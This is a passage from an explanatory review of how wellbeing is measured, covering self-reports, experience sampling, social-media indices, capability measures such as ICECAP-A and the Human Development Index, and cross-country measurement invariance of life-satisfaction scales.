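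People's general reports of their feelings match their momentary reports only moderately. In one comparison, general ratings correlated with averages over a week at 0.52 for pleasant feeling and 0.30 for unpleasant feeling. Other comparisons have found correlations as low as 0.20 and as high as 0.65, the highest using daily instead of momentary reports. Recalled pain and fatigue correlate with momentary averages at 0.81 to 0.90, so poor memory alone is unlikely to explain the lower correlations for feelings.

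One reason for the lower figures is that the two methods often cover different periods. A question about how someone feels in general covers months or years, while a week of prompts may fall during a holiday or a stressful time. *The Association Between Life Satisfaction and Affective Well-Being* (Berlin and Fors, 2017) addressed this in a survey of 252 Swedes by modelling stable and passing feelings separately and adjusting for the effect of current mood on satisfaction ratings. *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) found that general reports were more stable over a month than people's reconstructions of a particular day. This could mean that general reports capture lasting wellbeing better, or that they capture a fixed belief, such as "I'm a cheerful person", which bad weeks don't change.

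General reports also tend to be higher than the average of daily reports. *Global reports of well-being overestimate aggregated daily states of well-being* compared the two over the same fortnight and found a gap for satisfaction, meaning, feelings, nostalgia and searching for meaning. Since nostalgia isn't obviously good or bad, a wish to look happy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A correlation would not reveal the gap, because adding a point to everybody's score leaves the correlation unchanged. The word "overestimate" in the title assumes that the daily reports are correct.

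*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of both approaches, judges their measurement properties to be generally quite good. But experience sampling checks for errors of memory and judgement more than for dishonesty or poor self-knowledge, because every record is still a self-report, and someone who won't admit to sadness on a questionnaire may not admit to it on a phone either.

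### Bodies, behaviour and places

Physiological measures seem at first to avoid this problem. *Global life satisfaction predicts ambulatory affect, stress, and cortisol in daily life* (2016) describes a study of 115 working adults who rated their life satisfaction and then, for three days, reported their feelings and stress six times a day and gave saliva samples. Life satisfaction predicted their feelings, their stress and their levels of cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress.

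Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*, mention similar links between reported happiness and blood pressure, and between emotions and brain activity. They concede that a sceptic can accept all of this and conclude only that people's answers aren't random numbers. Blood pressure is an ambiguous measure of happiness. Brain activity alone can't show whether self-reports are accurate, because researchers usually learn which patterns accompany distress by asking people whether they are distressed.

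Behaviour is a better test in one respect, because it has consequences for the person. The OECD notes a link between job dissatisfaction and quitting, which is hard to explain if dissatisfied workers are only complaining on a survey. But a worker who hates her job and has no other offer will stay, so quitting also depends on opportunity. Illness and death are harder to interpret. If dissatisfied people died younger, it could be because they were already ill when they answered and the illness had lowered their satisfaction. Their answers would then contain real information about their lives, but perhaps mostly about their health.

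Zou and colleagues suggest using life events to find out whether errors in people's self-ratings or in their relatives' ratings of them lower the agreement between the two. Researchers could check which ratings change more after marriage, divorce or unemployment. In 2013 they knew of no study that had done so.

Oswald and Wu compared US states instead of individuals. They used survey data from about 1.2 million Americans, who answered the question "In general, how satisfied are you with your life?" on a scale from 1 to 4. After adjusting for income, age, education, marital status, unemployment, race and a few other factors, they estimated how much average satisfaction in each state differed from the rest.

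The researchers compared the self-reports with a ranking of the states that economists had published in 2003 without asking anyone how they felt. The ranking's method goes back to Adam Smith. People will accept lower wages or higher rents to live in a pleasant place, so wages and rents show how much they value its climate, scenery and safety. According to Hamilton College's *Wu Publishes in Online Journal*, the ranking covers sunshine, parks, crime, pollution and the cost of living.

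States' adjusted life satisfaction and objective quality of life correlated at 0.60. New York came last on both, while Louisiana ranked first for adjusted satisfaction and eighth for objective quality of life. The agreement is impressive because rents and survey answers share hardly any sources of error. It is also evidence that two of the rival ideas of wellbeing overlap, since the objective ranking depends on what people choose and the survey on how they judge their lives.

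However, the differences between states are tiny. Louisiana and New York are 0.12 points apart on the four-point scale. Averaging over thousands of people in each state removes nearly all the individual noise, so even small differences between states can correlate well with other measures. The 0.60 is therefore not comparable with the 0.42 between individuals and their acquaintances, and it is weak evidence about whether one New Yorker's answer is accurate. State and all the personal characteristics together explained only 11.5% of the variation between individuals.

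### Wellbeing in social-media posts

Social-media posts are also people's own words, but they aren't answers to a question. The Human Flourishing Geographic Index uses about 10 billion geolocated Twitter posts. Language models classify each post by whether it expresses, for example, happiness or anxiety, and whether it does so positively or negatively. In *Religious expression and well-being across countries and regions*, Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026) score each place and year by adding up the scores of the posts that express a given quality and dividing by the total number of posts.

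This makes the index depend on how often people post about life satisfaction. Suppose that in one country 50 posts in 1,000 are about life satisfaction, 40 scoring +1 and 10 scoring −1. Its index is 30 / 1,000, or 0.03. In another country only 10 posts in 1,000 are about life satisfaction, and all score +1. Its index is 0.01, so it ranks lower even though none of its posts express dissatisfaction.

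The same three researchers tested the index against surveys. Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026), in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, matched it by country and year with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values and beliefs, and with the European Social Survey. They estimated one factor from the posts and another from the survey for each subject, and correlated the two across countries. Using each country's average over the available years, they found:

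| Subject | Survey | Countries | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental and subjective wellbeing | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.25 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
| Religion | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Poor physical health | European Social Survey | 32 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

Only the result for religion is solid. The correlation for physical health fell to 0.23 when the researchers kept each year separate. The correlation for wellbeing could be zero, and leaving out one country, Greece, would raise it to 0.41.

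Wellbeing in posts matched wellbeing in the survey only weakly. Iacus and colleagues suggest this is because the two sources covered different things, but their loadings make that unlikely. The posts included inner peace, depression and anxiety, while the survey covered happiness, life satisfaction and people's sense of choice and control. However, all five indicators from the posts had loadings of at least 0.92 in absolute value on their factor, so happiness and life satisfaction alone would have ranked the countries in nearly the same way. Life satisfaction loaded on the survey factor at 0.96, so the comparison was already close to one between satisfaction in posts and satisfaction in surveys.

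Some of the disagreement is probably because geolocated users are a small and unusual group. But the same users and software produced better agreement on religion, although with so few countries the difference could be chance. Perhaps believers have a reason to mention God in public more often than contented people have a reason to say they are contented.

The high loadings also look like shared-method error. The five indicators agreed almost perfectly with one another but hardly at all with the survey, much as the schoolchildren's ratings agreed with one another but not with the word test. In their paper on religious expression, Iacus and colleagues accept that using the same platform and software may make different indicators vary together. They also cite earlier research in which two ways of analysing language produced markedly different estimates of regional wellbeing.

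Within the United States, happiness and life satisfaction, as expressed in posts, differ much more. Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, used 2.6 billion posts to compare about 3,140 counties, grouped into nine categories from most urban to most rural. Life satisfaction increased steadily from the most urban counties to the most rural, while happiness decreased. Happiness also dropped sharply in 2020 to 2022, while life satisfaction changed much less.

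Even so, counties with more satisfied posts also tended to have happier posts. The correlation was 0.81 in 2014 and between 0.44 and 0.61 in the later years that Iacus and Porro list. Across countries, the loadings imply a correlation of about 0.94 between the same two indicators, so a researcher with only the international data could easily conclude that they measure one thing. Some rural counties have few posts, which makes their scores noisy and will weaken the correlation between counties. But noise can't explain why one measure rises and the other falls across nine categories, although differences in who posts and what they post about could explain it.

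## Capability measures and reported wellbeing

Questionnaires, relatives' ratings and social-media posts all record how people feel or how somebody judges their lives. The economist Amartya Sen considered such evidence incomplete, because two people can live the same way despite having had very different choices. His capability approach distinguishes what a person does or is (functionings) from what they have a real opportunity to do or be (capabilities). Brother Tomas, who is fasting, and a destitute man who cannot afford food are both underfed, but only Tomas has the capability to be well nourished.

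Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, set out Sen's formal version of the capability approach. A person's happiness depends on their functionings, in a way that varies between people. Their advantage also depends on the other combinations of functionings they could have chosen. Tomas, who could have been a cook or a teacher, has a greater advantage than an equally happy monk who could never leave. Nobody can list everything a person could have done, so researchers look for signs of how much choice the person had.

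The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. According to *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing*, she prefers one list for all contexts, whereas Sen thinks each context needs its own. Nussbaum's view would gain support if people in very different places independently drew up similar lists.

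### Why contentment may mislead

Capability theorists distrust satisfaction scores partly because of adaptive preferences. People who live in deprivation may come to expect little and report that they are content. A woman who left school at eleven and cannot travel or take a job without her husband's permission might rate her life 8 out of 10 because it is easier than her mother's was. A ministry that looked only at satisfaction would see no reason to help her, and her claim would seem weaker the better she had adjusted to her situation.

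Anand and colleagues mention women who have adapted to unfair labour markets. Capability theorists do not accept that this adaptation justifies leaving those markets unfair. But Anand and colleagues add that nobody has a good account of how to treat adaptation in general, and that some adaptations seem healthy. Someone who goes blind and learns to enjoy life again, for example, has also changed her expectations, and few people would dismiss her satisfaction as a mistake.

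A capability theorist could say that Tomas's satisfaction score of 9 deserves more trust than Meera's 8 because he had alternatives when he chose his life. The orphan trained for the monastery since childhood could conceive of no alternatives, so his contentment is open to the same doubt as Meera's. On this view, how much trust a satisfaction score deserves depends on facts that the score doesn't include.

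Anand and colleagues cite evidence that people adapt more readily to changes in income than to changes in status, and they expect that people who lose capabilities will not adapt completely or immediately. If everyone adapted completely, opportunities and satisfaction would not correlate at all. A strong correlation rules out complete adaptation by everyone, but a small minority of people could still be like Meera.

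### Turning interviews into a capability score

Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast (2011) describe in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* how they made ICECAP-A, a short questionnaire for judging health and social care. They interviewed 36 adults from four areas of England, ranging from deprived to affluent, for 40 to 90 minutes each about what mattered in their lives. They wanted to find out why influences such as work or illness mattered. For example, a physics teacher who had gone six years without promotion was beginning to feel "left on the shelf", and the researchers treated this as a matter of achievement.

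The researchers sorted what interviewees said under five headings: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Eighteen of the interviewees then helped word the questionnaire. The word "stability" made people think of being "mentally unstable", so the questionnaire uses "feeling settled and secure" instead. Each heading has four possible answers, which for attachment range from "I cannot have any love, friendship and support" to "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support".

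To combine the answers, researchers need to know how much each one matters. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, obtained weights from 413 British adults. Each person considered 16 imaginary lives, out of 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and picked the best and the worst thing about each. If people often pick having no love as the worst thing about a life, that answer gets a low weight. The researchers scaled the weights so that the lowest answers add up to 0 and the highest to 1:

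| | None | A little, or in a few areas | Quite a lot, or in many areas | A lot, or complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

Moving from no love, friendship and support to a little adds 0.12 to a person's score, while moving from quite a lot to a lot adds only 0.04. The other four capabilities follow the same pattern, so a programme raises scores more by helping people who have almost nothing than by helping people who already do well.

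Suppose Tomas gives the second-highest answer to every question except the one on enjoyment, and those answers add up to 0.70. If he thinks about his actual days, he will say that he can have a little enjoyment, and his total will be 0.76. If he thinks about the pleasures he could have outside the monastery, he may say that he can have quite a lot, and his total will be 0.85. Only the second answer describes his capability. Al-Janabi and colleagues recognised this problem and planned to have people think aloud while answering, to find out whether they considered their freedom or just their present lives.

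Anand and colleagues distinguish choice from inability in one of their questions. They ask whether people eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week, and give the same score to those who do and those who choose not to. Someone fasting by choice would therefore count as able to eat well, but someone too poor to buy meat would not.

Adaptation may also affect the weights. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. They could not tell whether people became lonely because they cared less about company, or learned to want it less because they were lonely. If they learned to want it less, asking the public to set the weights brings back part of the problem that capability measures were supposed to avoid.

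### How closely capability and satisfaction agree

The best direct comparison is *Comparing the German Translation of the ICECAP-A Capability Wellbeing Measure* (Linton, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018), which uses answers from 2,501 people in Britain and Germany. About four-fifths of them had one of seven health conditions, such as arthritis or depression. ICECAP-A correlated with the Satisfaction With Life Scale at 0.66 in Germany and 0.68 in Britain, and at 0.52 to 0.77 within the separate health groups. The study's summary gives a wider range, 0.35 to 0.77, because it also includes correlations with two measures of health. The 0.35 is for one of those health measures among healthy Germans.

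These figures are not corrected for random error. The consistency of people's answers across the five ICECAP-A questions was 0.83 in Germany and 0.85 in Britain. If the satisfaction scale was as reliable here as in Margolis and colleagues' sample (0.93), the corrected correlations are about 0.75 and 0.76. The ICECAP-A, which is based on Sen's theory, therefore correlates with satisfaction about as strongly as Margolis and colleagues' eudaimonic (0.72) and hedonic (0.79) scales do.

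Health does not explain all of this agreement. Among healthy people, ICECAP-A correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (just over 0.6 in both countries) than with the more common health measure (about 0.35). In *Estimating the monetary value of health and capability well-being*, Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020) asked 1,373 British adults to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. A model containing ICECAP-A scores explained 56% of the variation in the answers, compared with 33% when the researchers replaced those scores with a health measure and kept the other variables, including income, age and employment.

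However, ICECAP-A is a self-report, so it shares a method with the satisfaction questions, and it asks about enjoyment, which hedonists would count as wellbeing itself. Linton and colleagues report how each of the five answers correlated with life satisfaction:

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Attachment | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Autonomy | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | 0.52 | 0.57 |
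| Enjoyment | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Stability correlates more strongly with life satisfaction than enjoyment does in both Germany and Britain, so enjoyment is not the main source of the agreement. But the stability question is also partly about feeling. It is about being able to "feel settled and secure", and the answers correlated with a mental health score at 0.64 in Germany and 0.69 in Britain. Autonomy is closer to a practical ability. In Britain it correlated at 0.60 with being able to carry out usual activities, but at only 0.25 with life satisfaction. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from the questions closest to feeling. Achievement is an exception, because that question does not mention feelings and still correlates with satisfaction at more than 0.5.

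A capability measure should also track freedom better than other measures do. Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, tested this with 418 British adults, who said how often three statements about freedom were true of them:

| | ICECAP-A | Health | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can do the things in life I want to do" | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
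| "Life is full of opportunities" | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "What happens to me is out of my control" (reversed) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

ICECAP-A has the highest correlation in every row, but of its six advantages, only the one over happiness in the first row was statistically clear. That advantage may be partly due to the happiness question, which offered only three answers, because such a coarse measure will correlate less with almost anything. The results fit the claim that ICECAP-A measures freedom, but they would be similar if it measured general wellbeing with somewhat less noise than the other measures.

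The same study found that people who had a job, a higher income or their own home tended to have higher capability scores. Living in an area with more crime or worse housing made no detectable difference. Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest that area statistics are a poor guide to any one resident's circumstances, which is probably part of the explanation. But the result would be the same if residents had grown used to crime and bad housing, and a questionnaire about perceived opportunities cannot distinguish the two explanations.

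In 2005, Anand and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British adults using a much longer list of more than 60 capability indicators, from housing and safety to political expression. They began with all the indicators as predictors of life satisfaction and removed the weaker ones until 17 remained. Together with two questions about employment, these explained 54% of the variation in life satisfaction among 778 people. The true figure is probably lower, because choosing and testing predictors on the same sample exaggerates the fit.

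Of the 17 capability measures, the two most clearly related to satisfaction were the question "Have you recently been thinking of yourself as a worthless person?" and whether people felt they were playing a useful part in things outside work. Both describe a state of mind at least as much as an opportunity, and a depressed person would score badly on them whatever choices she had. But satisfaction was also predicted by adequate housing, a yearly holiday and past racial discrimination in looking for work, which are harder to dismiss as moods. The results also changed little when the researchers controlled for personality.

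Their questions on violence show how a capability measure and a satisfaction measure can disagree. Women who felt vulnerable to violence were less satisfied with their lives, but having experienced violence was mostly unrelated to satisfaction. The exception was that women who had suffered domestic violence were less satisfied in an analysis that left out their fears for the future. A satisfaction theorist can say that the harm lies in living in fear. On the capability view, an assault shows that a person lacked security, even if she is later satisfied with her life.

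People who report one capability also tend to report others. When Anand and colleagues grouped people with similar answers, about 8% of the sample fell into a group that came last, or nearly last, on almost every indicator. Just over half of this group had health problems that limited their daily activities. The group resembles the low group that Goodman and colleagues found with satisfaction and flourishing scales, and it has the same possible explanations. Bad health can make people lose work, friends and safety. But all five personality traits in the survey also predicted which group people belonged to, so temperament may affect the opportunities people have or the way they describe them.

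### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index contains no question about feelings or satisfaction. The United Nations Development Programme publishes it for most countries and builds it from health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The *Human Development Report 2025* gives these figures for Iceland, which came first:

- Life expectancy is 82.7 years. The scale runs from 20 to 85 years, so health scores (82.7 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 0.965.
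- Children starting school can expect 18.9 years of education, which exceeds the maximum of 18 and so scores 1. Adults have completed 13.9 years on average, out of a maximum of 15, which scores 0.927. Education is the average of the two, 0.963.
- National income is $69,117 per person. The scale runs from $100 to $75,000 and uses logarithms, because an extra thousand dollars matters more in a poor country. Income scores ln(69,117 / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100), or 0.988.

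The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. Iceland's index is 0.972, and an ordinary average would give the same figure because its three scores are so close together. If a country scored 0.9 for income, 0.9 for schooling and 0.3 for life expectancy, the ordinary average would be 0.70 but the geometric mean would be 0.62. Wealth and schooling therefore make up less for early death under the geometric mean.

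Sen's ideas inspired the index, but it does not measure capabilities directly. Long life and schooling are functionings, and income is a means to many other functionings. Tomas's vow of poverty would lower his country's average income slightly, just as involuntary poverty would.

Countries with a higher Human Development Index also tend to have higher average life evaluations, but there are large exceptions. In rankings published in 2025, Costa Rica was sixth in the world for life evaluation and only about sixtieth for human development. Hong Kong was in the top ten for human development and below eightieth for life evaluation. Such gaps could be due to things the index leaves out, such as family ties and political freedom, but people in the two places may also use the answer scale differently.

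The general agreement is valuable because a country's life expectancy does not depend on how cheerfully people answer surveys. But, like Oswald and Wu's result for American states, it is based on averages, not individuals. It also partly reflects wealth, since income is a third of the index and people in richer countries tend to live longer and have more schooling. The agreement supports the view that health, education and money are associated with satisfaction, but it provides little evidence about freedom, which the index hardly measures.

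### Lists of goods drawn up by different routes

Another way to look for agreement is to compare different people's lists. Nussbaum reached her list of capabilities mainly by philosophical argument. The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* project, which began publishing in 2000, instead drew on discussions with some 60,000 poor people in about 60 countries. Among other subjects, participants discussed what they considered a good and a bad life.

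*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) used people's choices to estimate how much they value different aspects of wellbeing. About 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary situations that differed in several aspects, drawn from a long list. Their choices showed, for example, how much happiness they would give up for a little more security. Happiness and life satisfaction both received high weights, but so did several other aspects, which suggests that people do not regard either as the whole of wellbeing.

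The table below matches the main headings. For Benjamin and colleagues it includes only aspects to which people gave a high weight.

| | Nussbaum | ICECAP-A | *Voices of the Poor* | Benjamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Emotions, affiliation | Attachment | Social wellbeing | Family |
| Security | Bodily integrity | Stability | Security | Security |
| Control over one's life | Practical reason, control over one's environment | Autonomy | Freedom of choice and action | Freedom |
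| Health | Life, bodily health | None | Bodily wellbeing | Health |
| Enjoyment | Play | Enjoyment | Psychological wellbeing | Happiness |

Relationships, security and control over one's life appear in all four columns. ICECAP-A omits health only because its makers treat health as an influence on the other capabilities. Some goods appear in fewer columns. Nussbaum includes living with animals and plants, for instance, and the poor people in the World Bank's project put great weight on having enough food, money and possessions.

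However, the four lists are not independent. Al-Janabi and colleagues cite both Nussbaum and Ryff. Their interviewers also carried a list of prompts, including relationships, independence, health and religion, for subjects that did not come up naturally. Benjamin and colleagues took their aspects of wellbeing from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists, so freedom was an expected option. The weight that ordinary Americans gave it is better evidence, because few of them will have read Sen. The participants in the World Bank's project were probably the least influenced by theory, but the researchers who sorted their answers under headings worked in development, where Sen was well known.

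Sabina Alkire, an economist who works on the capability approach, compared many such lists in *Dimensions of Human Development* (2002), including Nussbaum's and the World Bank's. She found that they overlap a good deal, though they were drawn up to answer different questions. Some describe basic needs, some values, and others the parts of a satisfying life. Her own proposal builds on the philosopher John Finnis, who asks people to keep explaining why they do what they do until they reach reasons that need no further explanation. The researchers who developed ICECAP-A did something similar when they looked beyond a job or an illness to the reason it mattered.

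Broad headings also make lists look more alike than they are. Al-Janabi and colleagues match their "stability" with Nussbaum's concern for security against assault, and also see links with Ryff's "self-acceptance". These two ideas are so different that a heading covering both could cover many others. They needed broad headings because people can't weigh up imaginary lives with twenty features each.

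Agreement on narrower questions would be more convincing, and *Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments* provides a little evidence of it. Hungarians aged 50 to 70 answered both ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O, an earlier questionnaire for older people that covers attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. Their two scores agreed closely, at 0.876 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But some of the same researchers made both questionnaires using the same method, so the result mainly shows that this method gives consistent answers.

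What researchers leave out also depends on their purpose. Several of the English interviewees said that living in a just world mattered to them, and one mentioned prisoners held without trial at Guantanamo. Al-Janabi and colleagues excluded justice partly because no new drug or surgical device would affect it. They also feared that people would care about it so much that the other four or five headings would be impossible to weigh. They class justice among the goals people pursue for reasons other than their own wellbeing, a distinction they take from Sen.

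Even people who accept the same list of capabilities can rank lives differently. Among 413 respondents, Flynn and colleagues found one group of 216 who valued attachment most and another of 197 who valued stability most, with autonomy close behind. The two groups could disagree about whether someone with a secure, independent life and few friends was doing better than someone with a precarious life full of love.

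## Does a scale mean the same in every country?

Costa Rica's lead over Hong Kong in life evaluation may partly reflect how people in the two places answer surveys. Someone in San José may give a 7 to a life that someone in Hong Kong would give a 6. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, which holds when a scale relates to what it measures in the same way in every group.

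### Intercepts and loadings

The usual tests start from a simple model of how a person answers a question:

*answer = intercept + loading × underlying level + error*

The underlying level is what researchers want to measure, such as how satisfied the person really is. The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying level rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose underlying level is zero, so it reflects how easy a statement is to agree with. The error covers everything else, from misreadings to quirks of that question.

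Suppose people in two countries rate the statement "The conditions of my life are excellent" from 1 to 7. Both countries have an average satisfaction of 5 units and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 0.5 in Country A and 1.0 in Country B, perhaps because B's translators chose a weaker word than "excellent". The average answer is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5 in A and 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 in B, half a point higher even though people in B are no more satisfied.

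This wouldn't affect a study of how satisfaction varies with income, because an extra unit of satisfaction still adds 0.8 points to the answer in both countries. But unequal loadings would distort the comparison. If the loading in B were 0.4, an extra unit would add only 0.4 points there, and the same effect of income on satisfaction would look half as large in B as in A.

Researchers therefore test for invariance at three levels, each stricter than the one before:

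| Level | What is equal in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on which factor | The structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the factor correlates with other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels |

Invariance can also be partial, holding for some questions but not others. Before comparing averages, researchers usually want at least two questions with equal loadings and intercepts to use as anchors. Suppose the scale in the example had four other statements, and people in A and B answered them alike. The half-point gap on the fifth would then look like a problem with the word for "excellent" rather than a difference in satisfaction.

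### The Satisfaction With Life Scale in 65 countries

Most earlier tests of the Satisfaction With Life Scale compared only a few countries. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 56,968 adults in 65 countries and 40 languages. A network of 253 researchers collected these answers between November 2020 and February 2022 for a survey about body image and nature. Six countries used more than one language, which made 72 national groups.

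The researchers made their model stricter in steps and measured how much worse it fit the data each time. The fit index in the table has a maximum of 1, and values near 0.95 count as good.

| What the model holds equal in all 72 groups | Fit | Drop in fit | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of questions | 0.983 | | |
| Pattern and loadings | 0.961 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Pattern, loadings and intercepts | 0.853 | 0.108 | 0.010 |

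The five statements formed a single factor everywhere. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered one fit index slightly more than its limit allows, but a second index stayed well within its limit, so the researchers accepted equal loadings. The test for equal intercepts failed by a wide margin. The same test succeeded across genders and across three age groups, with drops in fit of only 0.003 and 0.008. Young and old people apparently use the scale more similarly than people in different countries do.

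To find out which questions were causing the problem, the researchers used alignment optimisation. If every country can have its own loadings and intercepts, the model cannot determine the country averages, because raising country B's average satisfaction and lowering all its intercepts to compensate gives exactly the same predicted answers. Of these equivalent versions, alignment picks the one in which loadings and intercepts differ least between countries, favouring a few large differences over many small ones.

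For example, suppose all loadings are 1, and B's intercepts start half a point above A's on four questions and one point below on the fifth. Setting B's average satisfaction half a point higher makes those four intercepts match and leaves a gap of 1.5 on the fifth. Alignment would choose this solution and flag the fifth question in B.

Swami and colleagues found that, for each of the five questions, the loading matched in 55 to 69 of the 72 groups, but the intercept matched in only 38 to 47. Just seven groups matched on both for all five questions: the English-language samples from Canada, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and the samples from Cyprus, Lithuania, Serbia and Slovenia.

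The researchers then built a model for comparing averages. They dropped Iraq and Nigeria, whose data fitted the model badly, and the Arabic-language sample from the United Arab Emirates, where the scale's reliability was only 0.47. For the other 69 groups, they required equal loadings and intercepts on just two anchor items, "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". They concluded that partial scalar invariance holds in all but three national groups.

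That conclusion is generous, because even this looser model lowered the fit by 0.014, more than the researchers' limit of 0.010, and the second index missed its limit by a wider margin. One of the anchors, the statement about an ideal life, is also doubtful, since its intercept had matched in only 38 groups, the fewest of the five statements. The researchers advise against comparing countries' raw scores on the scale, and urge caution even with averages from a model like theirs.

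The researchers suspect that the word "excellent" causes some of the mismatch, because people in some countries may think a person can be satisfied without excellent conditions, or may not want them. Translators can also turn "strongly agree" into "very much agree" or "highly agree". People may also have different things in mind when they judge their lives. In interviews they cite, Germans talked about basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good conditions such as a high income. Elderly men in Britain associated life satisfaction with contentment, and elderly men in India with closeness to their children.

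The test for equal intercepts failed even between language groups within the same country. This happened in all six countries where the researchers could check, though only narrowly in Canada, China and India. Language may not be the only reason, because the groups differed in other ways too. In Canada, the English speakers were 25 years old on average and the French speakers 38. The English-speaking Canadians and 16 other national groups were also mistakenly given five answer options instead of seven. The researchers converted these answers to the seven-point scale, and a separate test found no sign that the mistake had reduced invariance.

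The sample's other faults are more serious for anyone comparing averages. The researchers recruited whomever they could, mostly online, and didn't record how many people declined. The Japanese sample was all women, and the English-language sample from the Philippines included no women. Few countries from Africa, Central Asia, Central America or the Caribbean took part, and the pandemic affected countries differently during the survey. French-speaking Canada, Israel and Bosnia and Herzegovina ranked as the most satisfied. Britain ranked near the bottom, although it usually ranks above most countries in representative surveys.

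The single factor is harder to attribute to unusual samples, since it appeared among both Cantonese speakers averaging about 20 years old and Icelandic speakers averaging about 55. But all five statements are positive and share one answer format, so a habit of agreeing with statements would produce a single factor in any country, whatever people there thought about their lives.

### Twelve questions about flourishing

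The Global Flourishing Study has much better samples. It follows more than 200,000 people in 23 countries and territories, and the polling company Gallup, which collected the data, aimed for nationally representative groups. The study's flourishing index has twelve questions, two on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10.

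In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (2025), Zambelli, Tse and colleagues analysed the first round of answers from 202,898 people in 22 of these places. They linked two questions if the answers still correlated after controlling for the other ten. Life satisfaction and understanding one's purpose in life, for example, correlate at 0.41 but are not linked. Their correlation is explained by the fact that both correlate with feeling that the things one does are worthwhile.

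With all countries combined, 51 of the 66 possible links were clearly above zero. The strongest links were between questions on the same subject, such as the two about worrying over money, food or safety (0.65). Some links between different subjects appeared in every country. People who felt that what they did was worthwhile were also happier and more satisfied, and people with a sense of purpose were more content with their relationships and more inclined to promote good. In no country did having more of one of these goods clearly go with having less of another, other things being equal.

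The strength of the links varied widely between countries. A model with a separate network for each country fitted clearly better than one with the same network for all of them. Mental health had the least consistent connections. Its link with happiness was 0.36 in Australia, 0.03 in Tanzania and zero in Nigeria, and its link with life satisfaction was missing in Kenya and South Africa. The researchers suggest several reasons, including differences in age structure, culture and how people understand the questions.

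The ordinary correlations between the twelve questions also differ sharply across countries, which matters for the claim that one general factor lies behind all measures of wellbeing. They averaged 0.67 in Hong Kong, 0.46 in Britain and the United States, and 0.22 in Egypt. By a rough calculation, the first factor would account for about 70% of the variation in Hong Kong but only about 29% in Egypt. The six lowest averages came from Egypt, Kenya, India, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania. Psychologists such as Goodman, Margolis, Bjørndal and their colleagues found a strong general factor in samples that came mainly from rich countries, where different aspects of wellbeing seem to be more strongly correlated.

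Some of this contrast could come from how people answer surveys rather than from differences in their lives. Noisy answers would weaken all the correlations in a country, and people who tick the same part of the scale every time would strengthen them. It is reasonable to suspect this habit in Hong Kong, where even worrying about food, housing or safety correlated at 0.55 on average with the other questions, including those about character.

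Zambelli and colleagues also report that a network describes the answers better than any of the factor models they tried. This is only weak support for Bishop's theory that the parts of a good life sustain one another, because the network had nearly as many adjustable values as there were correlations to explain and was almost bound to fit well. A model with six related factors also fitted well, at 0.98 on the index used above, and adding a general factor above the six lowered this only to 0.97.

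*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* tests whether the questions work alike in each country, using second-round survey answers from 124,993 people in 23 countries and territories. Its method, Bayesian moderated factor analysis, allows each question's loading, intercept and amount of error to depend on a person's characteristics. For example, a question's intercept might be 4.0, plus 0.01 for each year of age, plus 0.3 for living in Japan. This lets researchers separate the effect of living in a country from the effect of its population being older. They start by assuming that most of these adjustments are zero, and keep one only if the answers clearly support it.

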